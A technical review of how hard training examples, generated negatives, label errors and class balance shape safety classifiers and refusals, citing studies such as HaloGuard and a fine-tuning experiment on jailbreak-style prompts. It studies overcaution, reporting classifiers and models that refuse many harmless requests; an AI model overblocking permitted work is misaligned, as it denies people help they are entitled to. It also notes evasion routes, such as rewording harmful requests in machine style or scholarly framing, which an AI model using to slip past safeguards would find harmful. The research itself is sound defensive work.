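To see what was wrong with the generated passages, Zhang and colleagues converted 2,000 queries and all their passages into vectors and grouped nearby vectors. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters made up only of generated negatives. No other kind of text formed its own clusters. When they repeated the generation three times, 1,085 queries had a negative in such a cluster in at least one run, but only 281 did in all three. The clustering was therefore mostly due to chance in the generator rather than to particular queries.

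They then used a language model to compare these outliers with the generated passages that mixed in normally. The model classed 88.8% of the outliers as generic, encyclopedic text, against 63.8% of the other passages. The better negatives more often got one detail wrong, such as the date or the person. For a query about when a certain bridge opened, a passage with the opening date of the next bridge along the river is a good negative, but a passage about the history of bridges is too generic. A benign prompt about privacy in general would likewise be too generic to be a good hard negative for a policy on stalking.

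### How style becomes a shortcut

More specific text did not solve the problem on its own. Having the generator first reason about why the relevant passage answered the query raised the generated-only score on mMARCO-zh from 0 to 34.58, but the score stayed at 0.05 on Natural Questions and 0.00 on TriviaQA.

Zhang and colleagues followed the training of the mixed model to see why. Training pushes a negative's score down with a strength equal to the probability that the retriever gives that negative. For an average generated negative, this push was 1.34 times as strong as for a mined one at the start of training, but only 0.0046 times as strong by the end. The retriever had become able to reject almost all the generated passages while still often scoring the mined ones too high, so it was probably recognizing the generated passages by something other than their relevance.

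They define the shortcut with mutual information. Let Z be the source of a negative (mined or generated) and s its similarity to the query. Then

I(Z; s) = H(Z) − H(Z | s),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the source before seeing the score and H(Z | s) is what remains afterwards. With 15 mined negatives and 3 generated ones, H(Z) is 0.65 bits. If the scores reveal nothing about the source, I is 0, and if they always give it away, I is 0.65. Zhang and colleagues count any value above zero as shortcut learning. That seems too strict, because generated negatives might score differently just because they are more or less relevant.

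They also argue that the generated negatives harmed the retriever after it had learned to spot them. Early in training, the gradient from these negatives pointed almost opposite to the gradient from the relevant passages (a cosine of −0.73), as it should if both depend on relevance. Later the cosine was −0.24, and the gradient from the generated negatives had grown from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of the gradient from the mined ones. This growth is hard to reconcile with the loss function, because a negative with 0.0046 times the pull should also have a tiny gradient, unless its score is hundreds of times more sensitive to the model's weights. The fall in benchmark scores is better evidence of harm than this measurement.

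A safety classifier could be even more exposed to this shortcut. If machine style predicts the label "benign", an attacker can have a language model reword a harmful request to get it past the classifier. The simplest prevention is to have the same model write an equal share of the harmful and benign cases, so that its style doesn't predict the label. A developer can check for the problem by training a small classifier to predict the source of each prompt. If it succeeds and the sources are unevenly divided between the labels, the safety classifier can also learn to recognize the source and use it to predict the label.

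### The repair

Zhang and colleagues' method, CausalNeg, changes how negatives are written and how they are used in training. A language model first lists the requirements that a passage must meet to answer the query. It then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them by substituting a related person or thing, shifting to a similar question, or violating a condition such as the year. The prompt also includes three mined passages, and the model is instructed to rewrite one of them if possible, keeping its style and noise. This cut the share of generated negatives that formed their own clusters from 24% to 3%.

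During training, the method adds a term to the usual loss L:

L + λ[−H + (P − 3/18)²].

P is the 3 generated negatives' share of the total probability of all 18 negatives, and H is the entropy of how that share is split among the three. The term adjusts only the generated negatives' vectors.

The full method averaged 66.55 across the four datasets, compared with 64.65 for mined negatives alone and 63.05 for the plain mixture. On TriviaQA, the researchers also tested each of the method's two parts without the other. Better-written text without the extra term scored 57.61, and ordinary generated text with the extra term scored 57.11, both above the 56.75 from mined negatives. The two parts together scored 59.02, which rose to 60.65 with ten generated negatives per query instead of three.

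It isn't clear why the training term works. Zhang and colleagues say that it spreads the generated negatives across the range of scores, but the entropy, H, is highest when all three have the same score, so it pulls them together. The squared part is meant to stop the retriever from dismissing them, but the penalty for dismissing them completely is only 1/36, and λ makes it about ten times smaller. The gains from better writing are easier to understand and more likely to carry over to other models. All of these results come from one small retriever, and another generator might leave different traces in its text.

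### Two more retrieval experiments

Sinha (2025) also found, in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, that generated negatives worked less well than mined ones. Four language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters each wrote five negatives per query, and Sinha used them to train DistilBERT, a small older model, as a retriever. Averaged over ten BEIR datasets, the retriever scored 0.292 with the generated negatives from all four models, 0.359 with negatives from keyword search, and 0.366 with negatives mined by a neural model. Mixing generated and mined negatives didn't beat using mined ones alone. A larger generator was not reliably better, since negatives from an 8B model (0.247) did worse than those from a 4B model (0.282).

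Sinha's generated passages had a different fault from the generic ones. Most were extremely similar to the relevant passage, and he suspects that some came close to answering the query. Those passages would be wrongly labelled as negatives, an error that generating them was supposed to avoid.

His retriever got worse but didn't collapse, possibly because his loss function also uses the relevant passages of other queries as negatives. These passages are real text, so the retriever can't identify every negative just by recognizing machine writing. The loss that Zhang and colleagues describe uses only mined and generated negatives, so in their generated-only runs the retriever could rely on that shortcut.

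Khattab and colleagues got better results with generated negatives than with mined ones on three of four models. The average score rose from 0.551 to 0.574 for a 0.6B model, from 0.549 to 0.560 for a 2B model and from 0.576 to 0.590 for a 3.8B model. It fell from 0.626 to 0.621 for a 7B model. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Their generator was much stronger than Sinha's, and their loss also included real passages from other queries. GPT-5 also received a mined negative along with the query and the relevant passage, so it had an example of real text that was nearly relevant. CausalNeg uses its three mined passages in a similar way. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found related real text first and had a language model base its edits on it, which gave more varied and more effective training examples. None of these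 papers measures the effect of the real text separately with a current model, but giving the generator some real text takes almost no extra effort.

### Pairs that differ only in intent

A paired counterfactual gives the classifier two examples that are alike in topic and wording but have different labels. The following pair is about getting into an email account:

- "How can I get into my flatmate's email without his password?" (harmful)
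- "How can my flatmate get into his email without his password?" (benign)

A simple classifier might look at two features. The first, k, is 1 if the prompt contains the word "password". The second, i, is 1 if someone wants to get into another person's account. The score is z = w₁k + w₂i, and both weights start at zero, so every prompt starts with a probability p of 0.5. The gradient on each weight is the error, p − y, times the feature.

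| | Error (p − y) | Gradient on "password" | Gradient on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Benign twin | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Both together | | 0 | −0.5 |

Training moves each weight against its gradient. If we train on the harmful prompt alone, a step of size 1 raises both weights to 0.5. The classifier then gives the flatmate's innocent question a probability of 0.62, only because it contains "password". If we train on both prompts, the gradients on "password" cancel and only the weight on intent rises. In the next step, the weight on "password" drops slightly below zero, because the classifier now makes a larger error on the benign twin than on the harmful prompt.

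A real guard model has no ready-made feature for intent, but the same cancellation weakens any cue that both halves of a pair share. Cues found in only one half remain, so from this pair the classifier could also learn that questions starting with "How can I" are harmful. A developer therefore needs many pairs, with accidental differences that vary from one pair to the next.

The method began with people editing texts by hand to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on only the original texts or only the edited ones often failed on the other set. Training on both seemed to help with new kinds of data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, reports these gains but warns that edited texts can introduce new misleading cues. A later survey, *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), reports that edits by language models helped with simple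 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, but were often poor for harder ones.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found such a cue in classifiers for harmful language. They trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech with and without edited posts, then tested them on posts that mention women, minorities and other groups. Training on edited posts reduced the share of sexist posts that a BERT classifier missed from 64% to 33%, but increased the share of harmless posts it flagged from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, misses fell from 44% to 24% and false alarms rose from 36% to 43%.

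The easiest way to make a sexist post harmless is to remove the word for women. If the editors do this often, the word appears in the sexist half of a pair but not in the other, and the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism. The results fit this explanation, since false alarms were generally worst when the edits had changed gender or identity words directly. The one exception was on HateCheck, a set of tricky test cases, where the edited posts cut a BERT classifier's false alarms on hate speech from 24% to 8%. Most of the edits for hate speech had changed emotional words instead, and the classifier no longer flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

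So the alarming words have to stay in both halves of each pair. Test sets for overblocking already do this. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, also does it by having a language model write a benign counterpart in the same style for each harmful request, and people then check the results. *DISCO* (2022) instead filters generated pairs with an existing classifier. This takes less work, but a developer who filters with the guard model being trained will throw out the cases it gets wrong, which are the useful ones. Mazza and Levi avoid this by having several language models debate each label.

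### HaloGuard's pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* is the largest attempt so far to build a safety classifier around such pairs. Its developers began with a written policy divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. The entry on accelerants for arson, for example, lists "pour pattern" and "ignition point" among the shared words, and analyzing fire investigation reports among the innocent uses.

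A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin in a single call. The call includes a real prompt as an example of length and tone, and both new prompts follow that style, so a classifier should not be able to infer the label from the style or from which model wrote the prompt. The developers found that generated prompts were longer than requested, so they adjusted the requested lengths to compensate. They add jailbreak wrappers, such as role-play, to both harmful and benign prompts.

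They drew the final corpus from a pool that contains 155,769 benign twins. In the corpus, 48% of records are benign but close to a particular harm, 35% are harmful prompts, and 17% are everyday requests. Both prompts in a pair, with all their variants and translations, go into the same split. Otherwise the classifier could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its twin.

The developers apply six quality controls to the corpus. One checks that each label fits the text and the policy. Another rejects or rewrites benign prompts that have drifted into practical instructions for harm. Filters remove refusals and empty or malformed text. A language model judges the records against the policy and rewrites those that have drifted from it. The developers keep the rejected and rewritten versions so that they can trace repeated errors to a bad policy entry or prompt.

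The paper reports that the pipeline still failed in several ways. About 3% of the citations to real laws, cases and incidents in the specifications for benign twins were wrong until a search-based check corrected them. A translation model refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data with a harmless label because the filter recognized only English phrases. The developers replaced that filter with one that compares meanings across languages. One model's translations into Yoruba often broke down into repeated words. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 out of 30, although a manual review found them accurate. The developers turned that check off for Amharic and some other African languages. An early version of the pipeline translated only harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script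 as a sign of harm.

The final results are strong in English. HaloGuard's 0.8B model averages an F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, where F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The best competing guard in the comparison has 7B parameters and scores 87.0. HaloGuard's 4B model scores 92.1, but its error rates are uncertain because one table lists 4.7% false positives and 7.7% misses, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%.

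The small model's lead is largest on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, where it beats the best competitor by 7.9 and 7.0 points. The developers had used the training portions of both collections as examples of style. They kept the test prompts out, but the classifier may still have benefited from training on prompts in a similar style. On Aegis, another of the seven, the small model scores 86.7, below the best competitor's 91.4.

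The 0.8B model has a serious weakness in languages other than English. In the developers' own multilingual evaluation, it flags 22.1% of benign prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian ones. Its training data has pairs in all of these languages, and benign prompts close to a harm make up a larger share of the data for Indian languages (55.4%) than for English (46.7%). The developers blame thin coverage and recommend more and cleaner benign examples. Whatever the cause, a large supply of matched benign prompts didn't prevent overblocking in Indian languages.

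The twins may also share a cue. Each takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or crime detection, and the specifications call for the viewpoint of a scholar or a defender. A classifier could learn that scholarly framing is safe. That would help attackers who can imitate the framing and do little for people who ask innocent questions bluntly. The developers also add educational and research pretexts to harmful prompts, which should weaken this cue, but they don't report testing whether it remains.

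No experiment in *HaloGuard 1.0* isolates the effect of the pairs. The classifier differs from its competitors in its base model, policy, amount of data, style examples and quality controls, and any of these could explain its lead. A direct test would replace the benign twins with the same number of unpaired benign prompts, written by the same generator on the same subjects, and keep everything else the same. Training the 0.8B model takes eight hours on two H100 GPUs, so the experiment would take little compute.

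## Labelling hard examples and checking the labels

A hard example is useful only if its label is right. In the methods described so far, the label comes from whoever labelled the pool or from the instruction given to the generator. Mazza and Levi ran the most direct test of whether checking labels matters. They generated borderline cases for a custom policy, trained a classifier on them, and compared three ways of checking the labels.

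| Label check | Accuracy on human-labelled cases | Accuracy on synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-critique | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The test sets had equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score about 0.5. The classifier learned very little when the labels were unchecked or checked by self-critique.

### How the debate works

The policies are narrow rules for particular products. For example, a customer service agent must never disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. For each training case, GPT-5-mini receives the policy, one aspect of it to explore, and a target label picked at random. It then writes a borderline case and gives a reason for the label.

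The same model then plays three roles in a debate. An advocate defends the target label and never changes position. Two judges label the case independently, one instructed to be lenient and the other to be strict. If both choose the target label, the case goes into the training set. If not, they read each other's arguments and the advocate's, then label the case again. If they still don't both choose the target label, the generator receives the objections and rewrites the case for the same label, and the debate starts again. The pipeline discards a case that keeps failing.

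In one run, the generator had to write a conversation that complies with the GPS rule, but it wrote one in which the agent breaks the rule by listing the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the agent declines to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centers, which makes it a good hard negative. Without the debate, the first version would have taught the classifier that the policy allows sharing technicians' coordinates.

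In self-critique, a single model criticizes and revises its own case. Mazza and Levi think it fails because nothing opposes the model's first judgement, so the model tends to confirm it. That would explain why self-critique doesn't help, but not why it would do harm. The drop from 0.58 to 0.53 may be chance, since their human-labelled test sets have only 112 to 200 cases each and the two methods tied on the synthetic cases. Self-critique also rewrites cases, so rewriting alone probably doesn't explain why the debate succeeds.

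The 27-point gain from the debate is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one task, which the paper doesn't name. The scores are closest to those for a policy on health advice. All 1,000 of the classifier's training examples were meant to be borderline, so it had few easy cases to learn from. Both authors work at Plurai, the company that developed the method.

### Why random errors do so little harm

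A result in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) seems to contradict this one. Na trained LeanGuard, a safety classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 conversations and flipped a share of the labels at random. Its average F1 on public benchmarks was 83.04 with no labels flipped, 82.16 with 10% flipped, 81.54 with 20%, and 80.56 with 30%.

A short formula explains most of the difference. Let p be the true probability that a prompt is harmful, meaning the share of harmful cases among prompts that the classifier can't tell apart. Let a be the share of harmful cases that labellers mark as benign, and b the share of benign cases that they mark as harmful. A prompt gets a "harmful" label either because it is harmful and the labeller is right, or because it is benign and the labeller is wrong. The observed probability of a "harmful" label is therefore

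q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b.

A classifier with enough data learns q, because it never sees p. If the two error rates are equal, the formula becomes

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5),

so as long as a is below 0.5, q is above 0.5 exactly when p is. The errors squeeze the scores toward the middle but leave the boundary where it was. *Label Noise* (2024), a theoretical paper, makes the same point about random noise of this kind: a learner can ignore it and, given enough data, still end up with the right classifier.

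Unequal rates move the boundary. Setting q to 0.5 and solving for p gives its new position, p = (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b).

| Harmful cases labelled benign (a) | Benign cases labelled harmful (b) | The classifier blocks if the true probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 |

If half the cases are harmful, the third row has wrong labels on only 15% of the data, half as many as the second row. Yet its classifier blocks any prompt with more than a 29% chance of being harmful. The direction of the errors can matter more than their number, and the errors among mined hard negatives are all in one direction, with harmful prompts labelled "benign".

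A developer who knows a and b can undo the shift by moving the threshold from 0.5 to (1 + b − a)/2, which is 0.65 in the third row. Equal error rates can also cause wrong decisions if the threshold isn't 0.5. If 30% of the labels in each class are flipped, q ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so a product that blocks at 0.03 would block everything.

Random errors also increase the number of examples needed. At a 30% error rate, the difference in q between a certainly harmful prompt and a certainly benign one shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so finding the boundary with the same precision takes about six times as many examples (1/0.4²). Na had examples to spare, since LeanGuard reached 81.43 with clean labels and a quarter of the data, but Mazza and Levi had only 1,000 cases and needed them all.

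Khan and Misri (2026) measured the effect of label errors in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained an encoder of the same type as LeanGuard to choose among options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with 2,818 training examples and by 5.6 points with half as many. Label errors also moved the scores toward the middle. The model was overconfident by 6.6 points with clean labels and underconfident by 24.3 points with 40% random errors, although part of this came from calibrating it on the wrong labels.

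### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula so far assumes that labellers make mistakes at the same rate on every prompt, but in practice they make more on hard prompts. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) lets a and b vary with the input, and the same formula applies to each prompt separately. The boundary stays in place if a and b are equal to each other on every prompt and below 0.5.

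Labellers who are reliable overall can still be wrong most of the time about one kind of request. Suppose they miss 60% of gently worded requests for help with stalking and never mislabel the benign ones that resemble them. If a prompt of this kind has probability p of being harmful, its probability of being labelled harmful is q = 0.4p. A classifier that learns these labels gives even a certainly harmful request a score of 0.4 and lets it through. If such harmful requests make up 1% of the data, these mistakes affect only 0.6% of all labels. More data labelled the same way won't help, because the classifier has already learned the labels correctly.

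Patterned errors also did more damage in experiments on text classification. Khan and Misri compared their random errors with "confusable" ones, where the wrong label is always the one that a well-trained model most often mistakes for the right one. At an error rate of 20%, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5% with random errors and to 79.4% with confusable ones. They estimate that the 2,818 examples were worth about 1,100 correctly labelled ones when the errors were random and 455 when they were confusable. They ran each condition only once. Their confusable errors are a mild version of the stalking example, because they depend only on the correct label and not on the message's wording.

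Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared a language model's real labelling mistakes with random and simulated ones. They trained a BERT classifier to identify how two things in a sentence are related, with about half the training labels wrong in each condition. Its accuracy was 65.1% with random errors, 59.8% with simulated errors that depended on the text, and 51.6% with labels from Llama-3-70b. Random errors largely cancelled out, so the classifier became much more accurate than its labels. With Llama's labels, it was only slightly more accurate than Llama, which scored 47.5%. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, but a classifier can still learn any mistakes they make consistently.

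Labelling errors that follow a pattern are also hard to clean up automatically. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) studied Hausa news texts whose topic labels came from simple word lists. For instance, a text that named an African country was put in the "Africa" class. About half the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 82.7% with clean labels to 47.0%. Removing the examples on which a trained model had the largest errors, a standard way to filter out wrong labels, barely changed accuracy (47.2%). In Yorùbá, where a third of the labels were wrong, the same cleaning lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 62.2%. The model had probably learned the word-list rule itself, so the mislabelled texts did not produce especially large errors.

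The pattern of labelling errors seems to matter more as the errors become more common. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compared two ways of producing realistic errors in image labels. At error rates of about 10–20%, models reached similar accuracy with both. At higher rates, well-known methods for learning from noisy labels could fail with one and not the other. A subset mined for hard examples can have that many wrong labels, although a whole training set rarely does.

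### Relabelling with a teacher model

Safety data have a similar word-list problem. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, collected public and private datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, and found that many of the labels came from keywords. They had a stronger "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason about each item and propose a label, then checked a sample of the labels it changed by hand.

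The teacher's labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 original text labels. The teacher changed 9,738 labels from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". If the teacher's labels are correct, almost all the errors in the original labels were of the kind that causes overblocking.

We can estimate a and b from the dataset's published totals of 27,108 passed and 21,110 failed texts, which appear to include the corrections. If they do, the original labels marked 36% of the benign texts as harmful and 1.6% of the harmful ones as benign. According to the formula, these rates move the boundary from 0.5 to about 0.23. Errors based on keywords aren't spread evenly, so the shift would be larger for texts with alarming words and smaller for the rest.

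The teacher may also have been too lenient, which would produce the same lopsided counts. Avinash and colleagues don't report how often they disagreed with its labels in their own checks. They relabelled the test data as well as the training data, so their classifier's good results partly measure agreement with Gemini. They also didn't train a classifier on the old labels for comparison. All three work at FutureAGI, which makes the classifier. *Protect* is therefore good evidence that public safety labels can be badly lopsided, but weaker evidence of how much correcting them helps.

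For images, they kept every original "failed" label and allowed changes only from "passed" to "failed". This lowers a but leaves b unchanged. If the original labels already lean toward "harmful", correcting them only in that direction makes overblocking worse.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each mislabel 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If they instead misread the policy in the same way on 5% of cases, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 5.3%. Adding a third judge with the same misreading only lowers the share that all of them get wrong to 5.0%.

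A judge that is the same model as the generator is likely to misread examples in the same way. Khan and Misri had one language model write their examples and then label them again without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the cases where the two labels matched. As they point out, this can't remove an error that the model makes both times. They later ran a model from another family on the test cases, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In roughly half of its disagreements about choices, or a third by a stricter count, it picked the "confusable" option. The remaining errors may therefore lean toward the more harmful kind.

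In Mazza and Levi's debate, GPT-5-mini wrote the cases, defended them and judged them, so all three roles could share the same mistakes. The lenient and strict instructions make the judges differ, but they don't give either one knowledge that GPT-5-mini lacks. The human-labelled test gives some protection, because a misreading of the policy would lower the classifier's score there. The classifier did score lower on it (0.85, against 0.99 on synthetic cases), but the human-labelled cases also came from a different source, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to shared mistakes.

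Using judges from different developers should help more. People still need to read some of the cases where every judge agrees, because shared mistakes remain there. If a reviewer reads 200 of these cases, chosen at random, and finds no wrong labels, the error rate among all such cases is probably below 1.5%.

### What a consensus filter throws away

Even when the judges are good, requiring them to agree can remove most of the examples near the boundary, which are the ones the developer wanted. Suppose a developer has 800 clear cases, which each of two judges labels correctly 98% of the time, and 200 ambiguous ones, which each judge is as likely to label "harmful" as "benign". If the filter keeps only cases where both judges choose the intended label, it keeps about 768 of the clear cases and 50 of the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous share falls from 20% to 6%, and the 50 that remain passed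 the filter by chance.

*SafeLens* (2026), on a safety classifier for videos, reports a similar drawback. Its developers found clear mistakes in an existing training set, such as a "safe" label on a video with unverified medical claims. They removed samples that seemed to harm training, and accepted that some were probably labelled correctly.

Rewriting rejected cases, as Mazza and Levi do, keeps more of them but can make them easier. One of their cases was meant to test whether a list of symptoms counts as health advice. The generated text described the discharge and irritation typical of different eye infections, and the judges couldn't agree on it. The rewritten version names the infections without their symptoms, so it passed but no longer tests that question. The rewrite of the GPS conversation worked better because it stayed difficult. The agent still gives out coordinates, but not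 those of employees.

### When the policy is unclear

Two judges may both read carefully and still disagree about whether a description of eye infection symptoms breaks a policy against "health advice", because the policy doesn't specify whether describing symptoms counts as advice. Until it does, neither label is right or wrong, and a teacher model or an extra judge can't establish a correct one.

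Such cases are common in safety work. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a dataset for guards that handle images and text, with risk graded on five levels. When people compared pairs of items from the same level, they judged the risk to be equal only 67.6% of the time. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) relabelled prompts from existing datasets under a common set of categories, and most of those originally labelled as discrimination or bias moved to sexual content. The review recommends a shared list of categories, detailed definitions and labelling guidelines.

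Cleaning can't fix this kind of disagreement. Agro and Aldarmaki also tested their methods on two English datasets with errors modelled on disagreements between annotators, and found no significant gain. They suspect that some of those labels were ambiguous to begin with.

One response is to give ambiguous cases a label of their own. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds "controversial" to "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. To find such cases, the team split its training data in half. On each half it trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and then ran both on the other half. Where the two conflicted, the case became controversial. (The report contradicts itself about which ratio makes a model stricter, so anyone copying the method should test this.)

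A product can then treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the largest Qwen3Guard model, the better mode depends on the benchmark. Its F1 on Aegis is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on the OpenAI moderation set it is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The benchmarks evidently follow different policies, so no single boundary suits them all. The model's published average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86.

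*DT-Guard* (2026) gets its third label from votes instead. If three votes on a case split two to one, it labels the case "borderline" and keeps it in the training data. The full process still discards about 42% of the original corpus.

Both methods can label a prompt ambiguous when it is only hard to classify. A strict model and a loose model will give different labels to any prompt near their boundaries, including a plainly harmful request in gentle wording. If that request is labelled "controversial", a product in loose mode will allow it. A third label should therefore go only to cases that people have confirmed the policy leaves open, or people should at least check a sample. The label also only postpones the decision, because the product still has to block or allow each request.

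### Deciding what to do with each case

The checks above suggest having two or more judges label each case without seeing its intended label and cite the part of the policy that decides it. Preferably, the judges come from different developers, and none shares a model family with the generator. A person then reads every case where the judges disagree with each other or with the intended label, and sorts it as follows.

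| Finding | Mined example | Synthesized example |
|---|---|---|
| The intended label is right | Keep | Keep |
| The policy clearly requires the other label | Relabel | Relabel, or rewrite if it is half of a pair |
| The text lacks a fact that the policy depends on | Drop | Rewrite to add the fact |
| The policy supports both labels, or neither | Send to the policy's authors | Send to the policy's authors |
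| The text is garbled or empty | Drop | Drop |

The part of the policy that each judge cites helps the reviewer tell cases in the second row from those in the fourth. The label is wrong if one judge has overlooked a rule that settles the case, but if both cite the same rule and read it differently, the rule is unclear.

Mislabelled cases, whether synthesized or mined, are often good hard examples once someone relabels them. But relabelling one half of a counterfactual pair would leave both halves with the same label, so the developer has to rewrite that half instead. The rewrite should keep the feature that made the case difficult, and it goes through the same check again.

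The reviewer should count corrections separately in each direction and for each category of the policy. In *Protect*, 28 text labels changed from "failed" to "passed" for every one that changed the other way. When the ratio is that uneven, the reviewer should look more closely at both the old labels and the teacher before anyone trains on the corrected labels.

Cases sent to the policy writers should stay out of training until the writers decide on them, unless the classifier has a third label for such cases. For a health policy, the writers might decide that describing symptoms is allowed but telling a reader which illness they have is not. That ruling should be added to the written policy, with the eye infection text as an example. The developer can then search the existing data for similar cases and relabel them all at once.

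## Balancing harmful and benign hard examples

A classifier can learn to overblock even when every training label is correct. This happens when most of the hard examples of a given kind are harmful, which is likely given how developers usually collect them. For example, after a wave of successful jailbreaks, a developer has thousands of harmful prompts in the jailbreakers' style and hardly any benign ones.

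### How far a one-sided training set moves the score

Take all prompts of a single style, such as long requests that set up a fictional scene. Suppose 10% of them are harmful in actual use but 90% are harmful in the training set. For a particular prompt x in this style, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is harmful:

P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × [P(harmful) / P(benign)].

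The factor in the first brackets is the evidence in the prompt itself, and the other is the odds of harm for the style as a whole. If nothing else differs between training and use, the evidence is the same in both. The odds for the style are 1 to 9 in use and 9 to 1 in training, so the learned log-odds rise by

ln 9 − ln(1/9) = 2 ln 9 = 4.39.

A classifier's raw score z is its estimate of the log-odds that a prompt is harmful, so every prompt in this style scores 4.39 too high. This means training has multiplied the estimated odds by 81. For example, a prompt with a 5% chance of being harmful has true odds of 1 to 19, but the classifier learns odds of 81 to 19 and gives the prompt a probability of 81%.

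| True chance that the prompt is harmful | Score if 10% of the style is harmful in training | Score if 50% is | Score if 90% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the last column blocks any prompt in this style that has more than a 1.2% chance of being harmful. The developer could undo the shift by raising the threshold to 0.988, but the shift affects only this style. In other styles, the new threshold would let through harmful requests that the classifier scored correctly at, say, 0.95.

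Too many hard negatives cause the opposite error. If only 1% of the training examples in a style are harmful, the learned odds are 11 times too low, and the classifier gives a score of 12% to a prompt that has a 60% chance of being harmful.

Mining makes the shift uneven across prompts. For any prompt, the shift is ln(a/b), where a is the rate at which harmful prompts like it enter the training set and b is the rate for benign prompts like it. A developer who mines hard positives picks harmful prompts that look benign to the current classifier. This raises a most among benign-looking prompts, so the harmless requests that resemble them get the largest upward shift. Real classifiers only approximate this shift, because they learn the training odds imperfectly and what they learn about one style of prompt affects their scores on others.

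### Hard harmful prompts with and without benign look-alikes

Gupta and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this problem. It concerns a language model's own refusals and not a separate classifier.

The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak-style prompts, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each one 64 times. Three guard models classified each answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. A prompt's hardness was the share of its 64 answers that were harmful. The researchers dropped 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer, since the model had nothing to learn from them, and five that always did, which left no safe answer to imitate. For each of the other 2,388, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the training target.

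They fine-tuned the model on five sets. One contained the hardest half of the pool (1,194 prompts), and another contained a random half. A control set had the same number of ordinary benign prompts, with answers from the model itself. The last two sets took the hardest half and the random half and alternated their prompts one for one with benign look-alikes. The look-alikes, also from WildJailbreak, are harmless requests with the elaborate framing of a jailbreak, and each came with an answer in which the model had complied.

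| Training set (8B model) | Successful attacks | Refusals of benign look-alikes | Refusals of ordinary benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control: ordinary benign prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

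Training on fewer than 1,200 harmful prompts made the model refuse more than four in five harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and almost a third of ordinary harmless requests. Fine-tuning itself accounts for little of this, since the control raised refusals of the look-alikes by 10 percentage points, while training on the hardest half raised them by 61.

Adding the look-alikes to the hardest half cut those refusals by 35 points, while attack success rose by 3 points. That trade-off suits most products, but the model still refused more than twice as many look-alikes as before any training. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did worse. It refused 14.3% of look-alikes before training, 90.0% after training on the hardest half alone, and 66.2% after training with look-alikes mixed in.

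Results for the 8B model were less encouraging on a second benchmark, WildGuardMix. Training on the random half with look-alikes made the model worse on both measures, raising the attack success rate from 3.2% to 4.4% and the refusal rate on the benchmark's benign look-alikes from 20.2% to 39.8%. Training on the hardest half with look-alikes lowered the attack success rate slightly, to 2.9%, but raised the refusal rate to 51.2%.

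### The hardest half against a random half

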